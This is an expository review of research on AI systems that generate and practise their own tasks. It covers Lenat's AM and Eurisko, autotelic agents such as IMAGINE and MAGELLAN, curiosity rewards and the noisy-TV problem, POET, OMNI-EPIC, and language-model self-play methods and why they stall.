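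Eurisko's own share of this work is uncertain. The program used about 1,300 hours of computing on the fleets, and Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so. He removed rules he considered wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. His impression was that he deserved 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and he thought neither could have won alone. Measuring the effect of his selection would require running Eurisko from the same start without it, and Lenat reports no such run.

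The tournament also gave Eurisko a fixed objective and a simulator for testing which of two fleets was better, neither of which AM had. Eurisko found many intermediate tasks for itself, but Lenat had chosen the overall goal. The result is therefore better evidence that a program can revise its own methods than that it can decide what to work on.

### Where did the discoveries come from?

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's first program, AM, to criticise a wider habit in artificial intelligence of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. This left other researchers with little to build on. They argued that AM performed impressively but that its techniques were somewhat obscure.

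The thesis partly supports these criticisms. It presents the heuristics as separate rules in English, but Lenat acknowledges in it that the code often combined several into large pieces, so he could not easily record what each rule contributed. When AM discovers the primes, a reader can therefore see which rule the thesis credits, but not how much the code omitted from the English version contributed. Lenat agreed with the general complaint about research standards and admitted some sloppiness in the write-up. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had described it, and that the complexity was in some of the rules.

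The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain what it did well and badly.

Lenat did have an explanation by then. He and John Seely Brown presented it in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1983), which they expanded the following year, and he also included it in his paper on Eurisko. They argued that AM was really a program that modified short pieces of Lisp. Lisp is closely tied to the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to the code for a useful mathematical concept had a good chance of producing another useful one.

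For example, a program can define two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. If we delete the part about first elements, the definition only checks that the lists end at the same time, so it means "has the same length". If we delete the part about the rest of the lists instead, it means "starts with the same element". AM produced both relations at task 42. Similarly, using the same number for both inputs turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

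AM's rules for detecting trouble work much less well after such edits. One rule is to generalise a concept if AM finds very few examples of it. Removing the condition would make AM generalise every concept, and replacing "few" with "many" would make it broaden concepts that are already broad. Both edited rules would run, but they are bad advice. Eurisko's slots were meant to make small changes to rules meaningful again, and Lenat reports that they usually did.

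This explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures, but it also makes AM's achievement look smaller. If most short edits to these definitions lead somewhere interesting, then part of AM's success came from the choice of language. Lenat and Brown did not compare AM with an otherwise identical program written in a language less suited to mathematics, a comparison that would have shown how large that part was.

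### Does a task inventor need a growing representation?

The history of AM and Eurisko suggests that how far a task-inventing program gets depends on whether its representation can grow, a claim researchers can test. Lenat and Brown came close to saying this when they identified finding suitable representations as a major bottleneck for such programs. They wanted Eurisko to extend its own vocabulary of slots as it entered new fields.

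To grow, a system has to do more than store additional items. AM nearly tripled its number of concepts, but it built them all with the same operations, described them with the same set of slots and judged them with almost the same rules. Lenat had assumed that the slots would never need to change and that AM would not need many more rules. In his thesis, he listed both assumptions as false but convenient.

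A fair test would give two copies of a program the same starting knowledge and computing time, but let only one add new kinds of slot, rule or basic term. SkillWrapper's invented predicates would count as an addition. If the claim is right, the fixed copy should run out of worthwhile tasks sooner, as judged by someone who doesn't know which copy produced them. If both copies keep producing worthwhile tasks equally well, the claim is wrong, at least for that starting language. The language matters because a system that writes its tasks as general program code may be able to express so many from the start that it doesn't reach the limit during the test.

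AM provides some evidence that the same rules can produce more when given a larger vocabulary. Lenat once gave it basic geometric concepts, such as points, lines, angles and triangles, without adding any rules. AM went on to define parallel lines and similar triangles, neither of which it could have expressed before. But it relied on a person to enlarge its vocabulary.

Eurisko could enlarge its own vocabulary, but in mathematics it added seven types of slot and still found no powerful rules. A program that invents its own tasks may need this ability to keep going, but it also has to identify which additions are worth keeping. In the fleet game, Lenat did much of that himself every morning.

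## How does a learning agent generate and reward its own goals?

An autotelic agent generates and practises its own goals. It tracks how well it does on each one and uses those results to decide what to practise next. It does this without a reviewer, whereas Eurisko relied on Lenat to weed out its bad ideas.

### The parts and the loop

Suppose a robot arm faces a table of blocks and has no instructions. To set its own goals, it needs a way to represent them, such as the target coordinates of a block, and a generator that produces goals in that form. Its policy has to take the goal as an input, so one network can push a block left or right depending on the goal. It also needs an internal test of success and a rule for choosing which goal to practise.

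These parts work together in a loop, which the survey by Colas and colleagues sets out roughly as follows:

1. Observe the situation, such as where the blocks are.
2. Choose a goal, either a new one from the generator or one from an earlier round.
3. Give the goal to the policy, let it act for a set time, and record what happens.
4. Apply the internal test to see whether the attempt reached the goal.
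5. Check the same record against other goals, in case the attempt reached one of them by accident.
6. Adjust the policy to make successful actions more likely.
7. Update the success rates, and in some agents also the goal representation and the test. Then go back to step 1.

Step 5 lets the agent learn from failures. If the arm tries to push a block to the left edge but knocks it into the right corner, the agent can use the attempt as a successful example of moving a block to the right corner.

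Many of the surveyed systems only choose among predefined goals. Others train a generator on the agent's experience. For example, a network can learn to produce images similar to those a robot has seen, and the robot then uses these images as goals. Such a generator can produce only goals that resemble what has already happened.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

A good selection rule avoids goals that are too easy or impossible. One common rule uses learning progress, the absolute change in the agent's success rate (SR) on a goal $g$ between two recent periods:

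$$\text{LP}(g) = \left|\text{SR}_{\text{recent}}(g) - \text{SR}_{\text{earlier}}(g)\right|.$$

The robot arm might have these results:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Stack two blocks | 20% | 50% | 0.30 |

If the agent chooses goals in proportion to learning progress, it will practise only stacking. Once it stacks reliably, its progress there also falls to zero and it moves on. Because learning progress is the absolute change in success rate, the agent also returns to skills it is losing. If its success at pushing drops from 100% to 85%, pushing has a learning progress of 0.15 and gets a third of the attempts.

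The formula gives zero both to an impossible goal and to one the agent hasn't achieved yet. The arm may be able to learn to stack three blocks, but its learning progress on that goal stays at zero until it first succeeds by luck. Agents therefore also try some goals at random. If the arm chose its goal at random on 20% of its attempts, it would still try to stack two blocks on about 87% of all attempts.

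A simpler rule is to practise goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those the agent achieves about half the time. Colas and colleagues point out that this rule fails when success depends on luck. A robot that tries to make a coin land heads will succeed about half the time, however long it practises.

The agent's true learning progress on the coin is zero, but it has to estimate its success rate from a limited number of attempts. With ten attempts in each period, the estimate changes by about 18 percentage points on average from one period to the next, through chance alone. With 100 attempts, the average change is about 6 points, but the agent takes longer to notice real progress.

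Learning progress also doesn't measure whether a skill is useful. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) looks for signs of progress in a network's weight updates. It includes an image-sorting task in which each label covers pictures from four visually distinct classes, so a network essentially has to memorise which pictures go together. Its success rate could still rise with practice, and the formula would count that rise like any other.

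### Why a random screen traps a curious agent

An agent can also reward itself for surprise, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 curiosity system. Suppose the reward is the squared error of the agent's prediction, and a screen in the room has a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the agent gets a reward of 0.25 at every step it watches. Once the agent has learned to predict the rest of the room, the screen is the only remaining source of reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as the "noisy TV" problem.

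*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which can trap an agent as a television can, because it can watch them forever without predicting every movement. The paper proposes predicting only those features of the world that the agent can affect or that can affect the agent. This excludes the leaves, but not a television whose picture the agent can change with a remote control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how the remedy failed in that case.

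*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed their learning, but in long enough runs, some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently.

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed fixing this by rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its reward on the same idea but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

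One difficulty is measuring improvement. If the agent compares its error on the same observation before and after learning from it, it can mistake noise for progress. Suppose it predicts 0.5 and the pixel turns white. It raises its prediction to 0.6, which reduces the squared error on that observation from 0.25 to 0.16, so it earns a reward of 0.09. When the pixel next turns black, the agent lowers its prediction and earns another reward, although its predictions are no better than before.

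*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this kind of one-step reward in a world where some cells were random. After 35,000 steps, the agent's average prediction error was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The paper's own method, which adds a learned critic, got the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps earlier than the one-step reward did. So rewarding progress may be sound in principle, even though a simple implementation can do worse than random movement.

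### Practising imagined goals

Colas and colleagues used IMAGINE, the agent that makes up goals by swapping words, to test directly whether an agent benefits from practising goals beyond those it was taught. They gave it ten kinds each of animal, plant and furniture, and supplies of food and water. Animals grow if the agent brings them either food or water, but plants grow only with water.

At the start of each episode, the agent chooses a sentence as its goal, and the simulated companion places the objects the agent needs in the scene. The companion gives no reward, so the agent uses the companion's descriptions of the outcome to train its own test of success. It treats the sentences the companion uses as true of the final scene and all other sentences it knows as false. The agent then uses this test to train its policy. Once imagination is on, the agent draws half its goals from the sentences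 it knows and half from those it has made up.

The 64 held-out test sentences cover five kinds of generalisation:

| What is new | Example | Test goals | Without imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour paired with an object | Grasp red tree | 4 | Very good |
| An object's name | Grasp blue flower | 8 | Fails |
| A verb paired with a category | Grasp any animal | 4 | Very good |
| A verb paired with an object | Grasp any fly | 4 | Very good |
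| A verb that works differently for a new category | Grow any plant | 44 | About half |

Averaged over ten runs each, agents that practised imagined goals succeeded on 76% of the test goals, compared with 51% for agents that didn't.

Most of this gain probably came from the 44 plant goals. Without imagination, an agent that had learned to grow animals brought plants food as often as water, so it could succeed on these goals only about half the time. If it also achieved all 12 of the goals it was very good at and none of the flower goals, its average would be 53%, close to the 51% observed. There was little room to improve on those 12 goals, and the word-swapping rule can't produce a sentence about flowers because the agent has never encountered the word.

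The agent learned to water plants even though the companion had never described a plant growing. It had learned a test of success from growing animals, and that test also worked for plants. When the agent set itself the goal of growing a plant, it got a reward for bringing water but not for bringing food, and over time it brought more water. The imagined goal was useful even before the agent could reach it reliably, because the agent already had a test for it.

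When Colas and colleagues trained that test separately, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.98 on known sentences and 0.64 on held-out ones.

### What happens when the goals make no sense

The word-swapping rule produced 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 were achievable, and all 56 were in the test set. The other 80 were impossible, such as "grow red lamp", or ungrammatical, such as "go bottom top". The achievable share is 41%, although the paper reports 45%.

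Colas and colleagues then changed the mix of imagined goals to see which properties mattered. An agent that imagined only the test goals, including the flower goals, did about as well on the test as one that used the word-swapping rule, so the rule's impossible goals did little harm. Imagining goals still clearly helped when half of them were removed at random. The agent improved about as much on plant goals it had not imagined as on those it had.

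When the researchers added more nonsense, in the form of a random string of words for every imagined goal outside the test set, agents with imagination no longer did significantly better than agents without it. Random strings alone had no significant effect on test success, so the benefit of imagination doesn't come merely from more variety in training. But the experiment doesn't show whether the nonsense itself did the harm or whether the agent had too many useless goals.

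Impossible goals also changed how the agent explored. It brought food and water to furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. An agent with only achievable goals did this no more often than one without imagination. Feeding a sofa achieves nothing in this world, but it would be a reasonable experiment in a world whose rules are unknown.

Imagination helped only agents that could already generalise. IMAGINE's policy applies the same network to each object in turn, so what it learns about one object carries over to others. With a policy that processed the whole scene at once, agents succeeded on 15% of the test goals with imagination and 17% without.

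Agents that imagined goals did better than agents without imagination that had the companion throughout training, even when they had the companion for only the first 10% of episodes. When the same amount of help was spread randomly over training, the two groups did about equally well.

The test suited the method because the word-swapping rule could produce 56 of the 64 held-out sentences. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) points out that IMAGINE learns only simplified sentences built from patterns. The experiment shows that practising new combinations can improve an agent's skills, but an agent with a richer language would have many more combinations to sort through.

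### PowerPlay: inventing the task and the skill together

IMAGINE doesn't check whether it can already achieve an imagined goal. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a system that makes this check central. PowerPlay searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modified version of its problem solver. It accepts a pair if

- the old solver can't do the task,
- the modified solver can, and
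- the modified solver can still do every earlier task.

Suppose the solver can add two numbers. PowerPlay would reject "add 3 and 4" because the solver can already do it. It would accept "add 3, 4 and 5" if the solver failed at first but succeeded after a small change, such as running the addition routine twice. It would skip factorising a huge number if it found no solver that could do it in the time available.

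The system takes the first pair that passes, so it favours tasks that are quick to invent, solve and check. In one version, it searches through programs that each propose a task and a change to the solver. Each program $p$ gets a running time of

$$P(p) \times t,$$

where $P(p)$ is the probability assigned to the program in advance, and $t$ doubles after each unsuccessful round. If $P(p) = 2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times as long as a 20-bit one. PowerPlay can also accept the task of doing an old task faster or with less storage.

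Many of the first tasks will be trivial, such as copying an input to the output. Once the solver can copy any input, PowerPlay rejects further copying tasks. But it could keep accepting new arbitrary facts, such as "answer 7302 when the input is 5". Schmidhuber responds that limited storage will eventually force the solver to reuse its code, and that even before then, reuse will often be easier than starting afresh. Reusing code makes the system more efficient, but it doesn't make its tasks worthwhile.

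Checking for forgetting could become very slow, because a solver with 1,000 skills might need 1,000 tests after every change. PowerPlay can avoid most of these tests by recording which parts of the solver each task uses, then retesting only the tasks that a change could affect. This favors solvers that keep skills in separate modules. In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) found that a recurrent neural network trained this way divided itself into modules and often reused code from skills it had invented earlier.

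Schmidhuber acknowledges that the search is greedy, so a long series of easy tasks may delay a harder, more valuable one. Self-invented tasks may also fail to help with the tasks people care about, or even slow the system down on them, so he calls for research into when such tasks help. According to Sigaud and colleagues, researchers who build programs that generate training tasks automatically often cite PowerPlay.

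### Language models and very large goal spaces

A language model knows something about the world from its training, so it should rarely propose impossible goals such as growing a lamp. But its goals may still be poor practice for the agent. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the model never proposed a goal that involved two objects.

Some researchers have used a language model for the whole loop. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov and colleagues prompt an agent to propose its own tasks and let it keep notes in files. Cloos and colleagues point out that Nachkov and colleagues built in task generation as a separate stage and evaluated the agent only qualitatively. Unlike IMAGINE, this agent doesn't change a policy through practice, so a task it invents can affect its later behaviour only through its context and notes.

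A large supply of goals makes choosing harder for an agent that learns from practice. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 248 million weights in Little-Zoo, a text world with 25,000 goals. Each goal paired an instruction with a starting scene, and in 80% of them the scene made the instruction impossible. For example, an agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to obtain plants first. Only about 25 goals (0.1%) involved growing a carnivore in a scene that made it possible.

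The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, which is only 20 attempts per goal if it spreads them evenly. Estimating learning progress on each goal from just two periods of ten attempts would use up all of its training. Stopping to test every goal repeatedly would take far too long. Earlier systems often avoided this problem by having an expert group similar goals.

MAGELLAN instead trains a separately adjusted copy of the agent's language model to predict its chance of success. The copy reads a goal $g$ and outputs an estimate $C(g)$, which it learns from recent attempts. MAGELLAN also keeps older versions of this predictor, so it can calculate

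$$\text{LP}(g) = \left|C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\right|.$$

The predictor also works for goals the agent has never tried. If the agent gets better at growing one plant, the predictor can raise its estimates for other plants, because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways. When Gaven and colleagues froze the language model's own weights, the results were poor, so the model's prior knowledge of language wasn't enough.

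With MAGELLAN, the agent reached at least 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. It did not reach this level when it chose goals at random or when it measured learning progress separately for each goal. A method that used groups of goals defined by an expert learned faster, mainly because the expert had put all the impossible goals in one group, which the agent could easily avoid.

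Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictor on unseen goals. Its estimates differed from the actual success rates by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for a method that assumed the agent would fail at any goal it had not tried. The predictor was least accurate on carnivores, with an average error of 0.30.

The researchers then replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was making progress on carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN recognised similar new goals and kept up with the expert groups. If the agent had stopped making progress on everything, MAGELLAN had no progress to follow, and the expert groups found promising goals sooner.

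These experiments used a small model in a carefully controlled world and measured success without letting the agent adapt to a goal first. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress after the agent has adapted, which might suit agents that can work out a new task in a few attempts, but leaves this for future work.

### What the designer still supplies

None of these systems makes all the parts of an autotelic agent for itself:

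| Part | IMAGINE | PowerPlay | MAGELLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Recombinations of the companion's sentences | Any task in a set the user defines | 25,000 supplied goals |
| Generator | A word-swapping rule | A search through programs | None |
| Test of success | Learned from the companion's descriptions | Invented with the task | Supplied by the environment |
| Choice of goal | Random, half known and half imagined | The first pair that passes | Predicted learning progress |

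PowerPlay in principle leaves the most for the system to decide, because it can invent a task's test along with the task. But the user still defines which tasks and solvers are possible, and designs the search that determines which ones the system finds first. IMAGINE learns its test, but it depends on the companion to describe outcomes and arrange each scene. MAGELLAN has the most sophisticated rule for selecting goals, but it doesn't invent any.

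Designers also decide what counts as progress. Cloos and colleagues argue that, across the field, an engineered signal or generator, such as a reward for novelty or learning progress, still defines how the agent develops. An agent may therefore choose every goal it practises using a rule that its designers set.

A system can generate new goals forever without going beyond the kind of goal its designer supplied. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goals are to count to higher and higher numbers. The agent never runs out of goals, but a demanding observer would soon stop finding them new. They distinguish this from a process that also generates new goal spaces, as if the agent moved on from counting to geometry.

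Designers even choose what the robot arm can perceive. If its sensors detect only where the blocks are, it can't set itself the goal of sorting them by colour. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020) propose in *DREAM Architecture* that robots build new representations of what they can perceive and do, in a process slower than ordinary learning. Because an arm that moves at random rarely touches anything, it collects little useful data at first, so they start the robot with representations designed by people. The robot can stop using these once it has enough experience to build its own.

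## Can a system keep inventing new tasks without running dry?

A system that invents tasks can run dry in two ways. It may use up the tasks it can express, or it may keep drawing from a small part of a much larger space of possible tasks. A richer way of describing tasks helps with the first problem. The second is harder to notice, because thousands of differently worded tasks can all exercise the same skill.

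### POET: inventing obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. The courses can contain stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. Eight numbers, such as the heights of the lowest and highest stumps, describe each course, and a random seed determines the details. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

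POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** Take courses whose walkers already score at least 200 and change some of the numbers at random, for example by making the widest gap a little wider.
2. **Filter.** Try a copy of the old course's walker on each new course. Keep the course only if the score is between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and prefer those least like earlier courses.
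3. **Train.** Improve each walker on its own course. The training method tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the better ones.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Transfer can help in ways that would be hard to plan. In one run, a walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. POET put a copy of it on a course with stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to flat ground, where it replaced the crouching one and scored 349 after more training. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of further training. In runs without transfer, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

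To test whether the invented courses mattered, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had solved. They made five attempts at each course, and the best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. Many walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried a series of courses that led gradually from flat ground to the target, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest of three course categories, but not for the other two.

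The comparison favours POET because every target was a course it had already solved. It shows that an indirect route can teach skills that a direct one misses, but not that POET could solve a course someone chose in advance, which Wang and colleagues don't promise.

### Detecting a plateau

Most of the same researchers later developed a way to tell when such a system has stopped producing useful challenges. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) count a course if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far, and if the system eventually solves it. A course that an old walker can already cross easily doesn't count. They call the total ANNECS, for "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved". It can't fall, and it stops rising when the system stops producing courses that meet both conditions.

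In the original POET, ANNECS levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The eight numbers that described each course had maximum values and could represent only a few kinds of obstacle. Enhanced POET describes the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns a height. Mutations can add units and connections to this network, so the landscapes can become more and more detailed. With Enhanced POET, ANNECS rose almost steadily for 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The rise slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to solve.

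The new version needed another way to measure novelty because it no longer had the eight numbers to compare. It ranks all the walkers on each course and measures the difference between two courses by how much their rankings differ. A walker that holds one leg up wastes energy and may come last on flat ground, but may come first among high stumps. With five walkers, the ranks are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5. Swapping two neighbours gives a distance of 0.35 between courses, while reversing the whole ranking gives 1.58. This measure works for any task on which a system can score its agents. On the original courses, it needed about 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to get similar results.

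The original POET could only invent tasks within a range its designers had set. Enhanced POET has no fixed limit on the shape of the ground, but its task is always to walk from left to right. Wang and colleagues expect even this version to level off eventually, once it runs out of new landscapes that the walker could physically cross.

### OMNI-EPIC: retrieving old tasks to write new ones

POET's new courses come from random changes, and it uses its store of old courses mainly to avoid repeating them. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe a system that comes much closer to inventing tasks by association. It keeps an archive of past tasks, which starts with three descriptions supplied by the researchers, and each round works as follows:

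1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including ones the robot failed to learn.
2. Show these to a language model and ask it to describe a new task that is both interesting and learnable.
3. Have a language model write the task as Python code, including the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, return the error messages to the model, up to five times.
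4. Ask a model whether the task is interestingly new compared with the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard it if not.
5. Train a simulated robot on the task, starting from the skills it used for the most similar task it has mastered.
6. Store the task as a success, or revise it if the robot fails. After several failed revisions, store it as a failure.

The result is a complete task, with a goal and a test of success. In one run, the system took a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments from its archive and combined them into a bridge with both. The robot learned to cross it by building on what it had learned on the moving bridge. Failures were also useful. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms didn't involve pushing.

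Retrieval here supplies material for new tasks, helps the judge spot near-duplicates, and finds skills for the robot to start from. Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks so that each task can be a stepping stone to the next. Mednick's theory would favour more remote combinations, but a robot may not be able to learn those.

Without the archive, the tasks were less varied and the system made less progress on a version of ANNECS that also requires tasks to be interesting. Removing the requests for interesting tasks and the judge had similar effects. But the researchers ran each version only three times to measure variety. Even if every run of the full system beat every run of a weaker version, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The progress measure also relies on a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, and the full system had used such a model to select its tasks.

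The comparison suggests that some memory of past tasks helps, but it can't show whether similarity matters, because it removed the archive altogether. A fairer test of association would compare using similar past tasks with using random ones.

The generated tests of success were also unreliable. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgments agreed with the tests only 72.7% of the time. A system can therefore keep adding tasks to its archive as solved when some of them aren't.

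OMNI-EPIC showed no plateau, but its runs were short. The longest had 200 rounds, and to save time the researchers assumed that the robot would succeed at every task. Tasks in that run included kicking a ball at a moving target, delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, although none of the starting tasks included moving objects. The system wrote its tasks in Python, which can in principle describe any task that a computer can simulate, but as built it wrote them for one physics simulator, and in these experiments it used one robot with six possible actions. That simulator and robot limit the variety of its tasks, though the runs were too short to reach the limit.

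### Absolute Zero: proposing and solving programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a single language model both to invent and to solve programming problems. Each problem has a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that reverses a list turns the input (1, 2, 3) into (3, 2, 1). The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples.

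To make most of these problems, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers, so people don't have to write an answer key. The system stores every valid problem, and when it asks the model for a new one, it shows the model a few stored problems and asks for something different. It picks these examples at random, while OMNI-EPIC picks them by similarity.

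The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $s$ over several attempts:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1, \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 |

This reward is largest when the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four earn only 0.5. But very hard problems have a low expected reward, because the solver will usually fail all eight times and the proposer will get zero. The expected reward is highest, at about 0.65, for problems that the solver has a 26% chance of getting right on each attempt.

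The researchers started one run from a coding model with 7 billion weights. Its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Overall gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for 3 billion weights to 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests resembling the problems it practised, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the larger two kept improving beyond 200 training steps.

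The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training, since the model had already learned from a large amount of human writing and code. These scores show that the invented problems were useful practice, but not that they kept becoming more varied. The designers fixed the three forms of problem and excluded programs with random results. There are endless possible programs within those limits, so the model is unlikely to run out, but it might explore only a small part of them.

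### Why self-play stalls

Later work suggests that this happens, at least in some systems where a language model writes problems for itself. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and starts with no questions or answers from people. It improved one model with 4 billion weights by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on tests of general reasoning.

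R-Zero has no program to check the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the challenger's reward as

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If five out of ten attempts give the answer 12, the challenger gets the full reward of 1. If all ten do, it gets nothing. The solver then trains on 12 as the correct answer, even if it is wrong.

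*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's early gains often shrink as training continues, and describes two kinds of hidden repetition. Questions within one batch may differ but repeat those of earlier batches, because the system checks for variety only within a batch. Questions may also differ in wording but need nearly the same reasoning, as when "How many apples are left?" and "How many trains are left?" both require one subtraction. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise found that the proposer stagnates early in training, and that standard measures of word variety don't detect it.

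One likely cause is that the model generates questions to which it already assigns a high probability. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that this favours tidy, familiar tasks over rare ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors or unusual paradoxes. Asking for more variety may not be enough. *Tool-R0* (2026) describes how a model given only a general request for diverse tasks keeps returning to a few common patterns.

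Another cause is that mistakes accumulate. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out that errors in invented questions and answers get worse as the model trains on them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model's attempts all agree on a wrong answer, so the model becomes confident in it and can't recognise the error.

A reliable way to check answers doesn't always prevent collapse. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven training set-ups on each of two tasks whose correct answers a program could compute. Regardless of the reward, training collapsed permanently when the researchers removed the gate that controls which proposed problems enter the training data. When the solver rewarded itself without using the correct answers, giving the proposer access to them made the collapse faster.

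There may also be too little for the solver to learn. Liu and colleagues note that a challenger and a solver with the same knowledge can't easily surprise each other. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues more generally that self-play stalls when it stops adding information the model can learn. This resembles the two conditions for open-endedness, since new problems must be both unfamiliar and learnable.

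Most of these papers propose a remedy and compare it with an earlier system, so their authors have a reason to emphasise that system's decline. Many of the experiments used small models, and stronger ones might take longer to stall. Still, several groups have reported similar problems.

### Bringing in new material

SPICE tries to solve both the shortage of information and the errors by letting the challenger read documents that the solver can't see. The challenger writes a question and takes the answer from the document. The challenger's reward is highest when the solver gets the question right half the time. In the main experiment, SPICE used 20,000 documents and raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights from 35.8% to 44.9%.

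The questions also got harder during training. A fixed version of the solver answered 55% of an early challenger's questions but only 35% of a later one's. Liu and colleagues found that self-play without the documents improved the model less and didn't keep producing suitable challenges. But the documents come from outside the system, so SPICE gets much of its variety from what people have written.

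Other remedies also depend on people. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's loop a sample of human-made problems, either 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. *Tool-R0* draws each task's subject and the number of tools it needs from a user-defined distribution, which spreads the tasks more evenly but only within the range the user set.

*R-Diverse* relies more on the system's own memory. It records past questions and penalises the challenger for repeating them in later rounds. It also compares questions by the reasoning they need instead of their wording. Across ten tests, the model kept improving for more rounds than with earlier methods. Memory helps this system avoid repeating what it has already done, whereas OMNI-EPIC uses memory to build on past tasks.

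In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the share of proposed tasks that passed a set of basic checks rose from about 45% to 80% during training, and the task descriptions grew from about 25 to 35 word-pieces. The proposer clearly got better at writing usable tasks, but it could have done so while repeating the same few kinds, so these measures don't show whether the tasks became more varied.

### Rewarding what a task teaches

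A task's success rate is easy to measure, but it doesn't show what the solver would learn from the task. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills. For example, a model might get half of its long multiplications and half of its geometry proofs right, but only practicing the proofs would help it with a geometry exam.

CompassPlay therefore compares how training on a proposed task would change the model's weights with how training on a set of reference problems would change them. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in similar directions. This makes the tasks more useful for a chosen purpose, but someone has to choose the reference problems. The method may also steer the system away from tasks whose value the reference problems don't capture.

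The dreaming phase in *Language Models Need Sleep* measures learning more directly. The model reads some material and writes several "dreams", pieces of training text based on it. It keeps the most promising ones, judged by how they would change its weights, along with a few random ones for variety. It then trains a separate copy of itself on each dream and tests the copy. The reward is 1 if the copy improves and 0 otherwise, and training on these rewards teaches the model to write better dreams.

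The model makes its own curriculum but doesn't choose what the curriculum is for. The researchers supply the task, including its material and test, so the dreams stay within limits set in advance. The dreaming phase is a proof of concept built on an earlier method called SEAL, which sampled only from what the model already knew. The researchers added random mixing of unrelated knowledge to take the dreams further, but Zahn and colleagues report that it contributed little.

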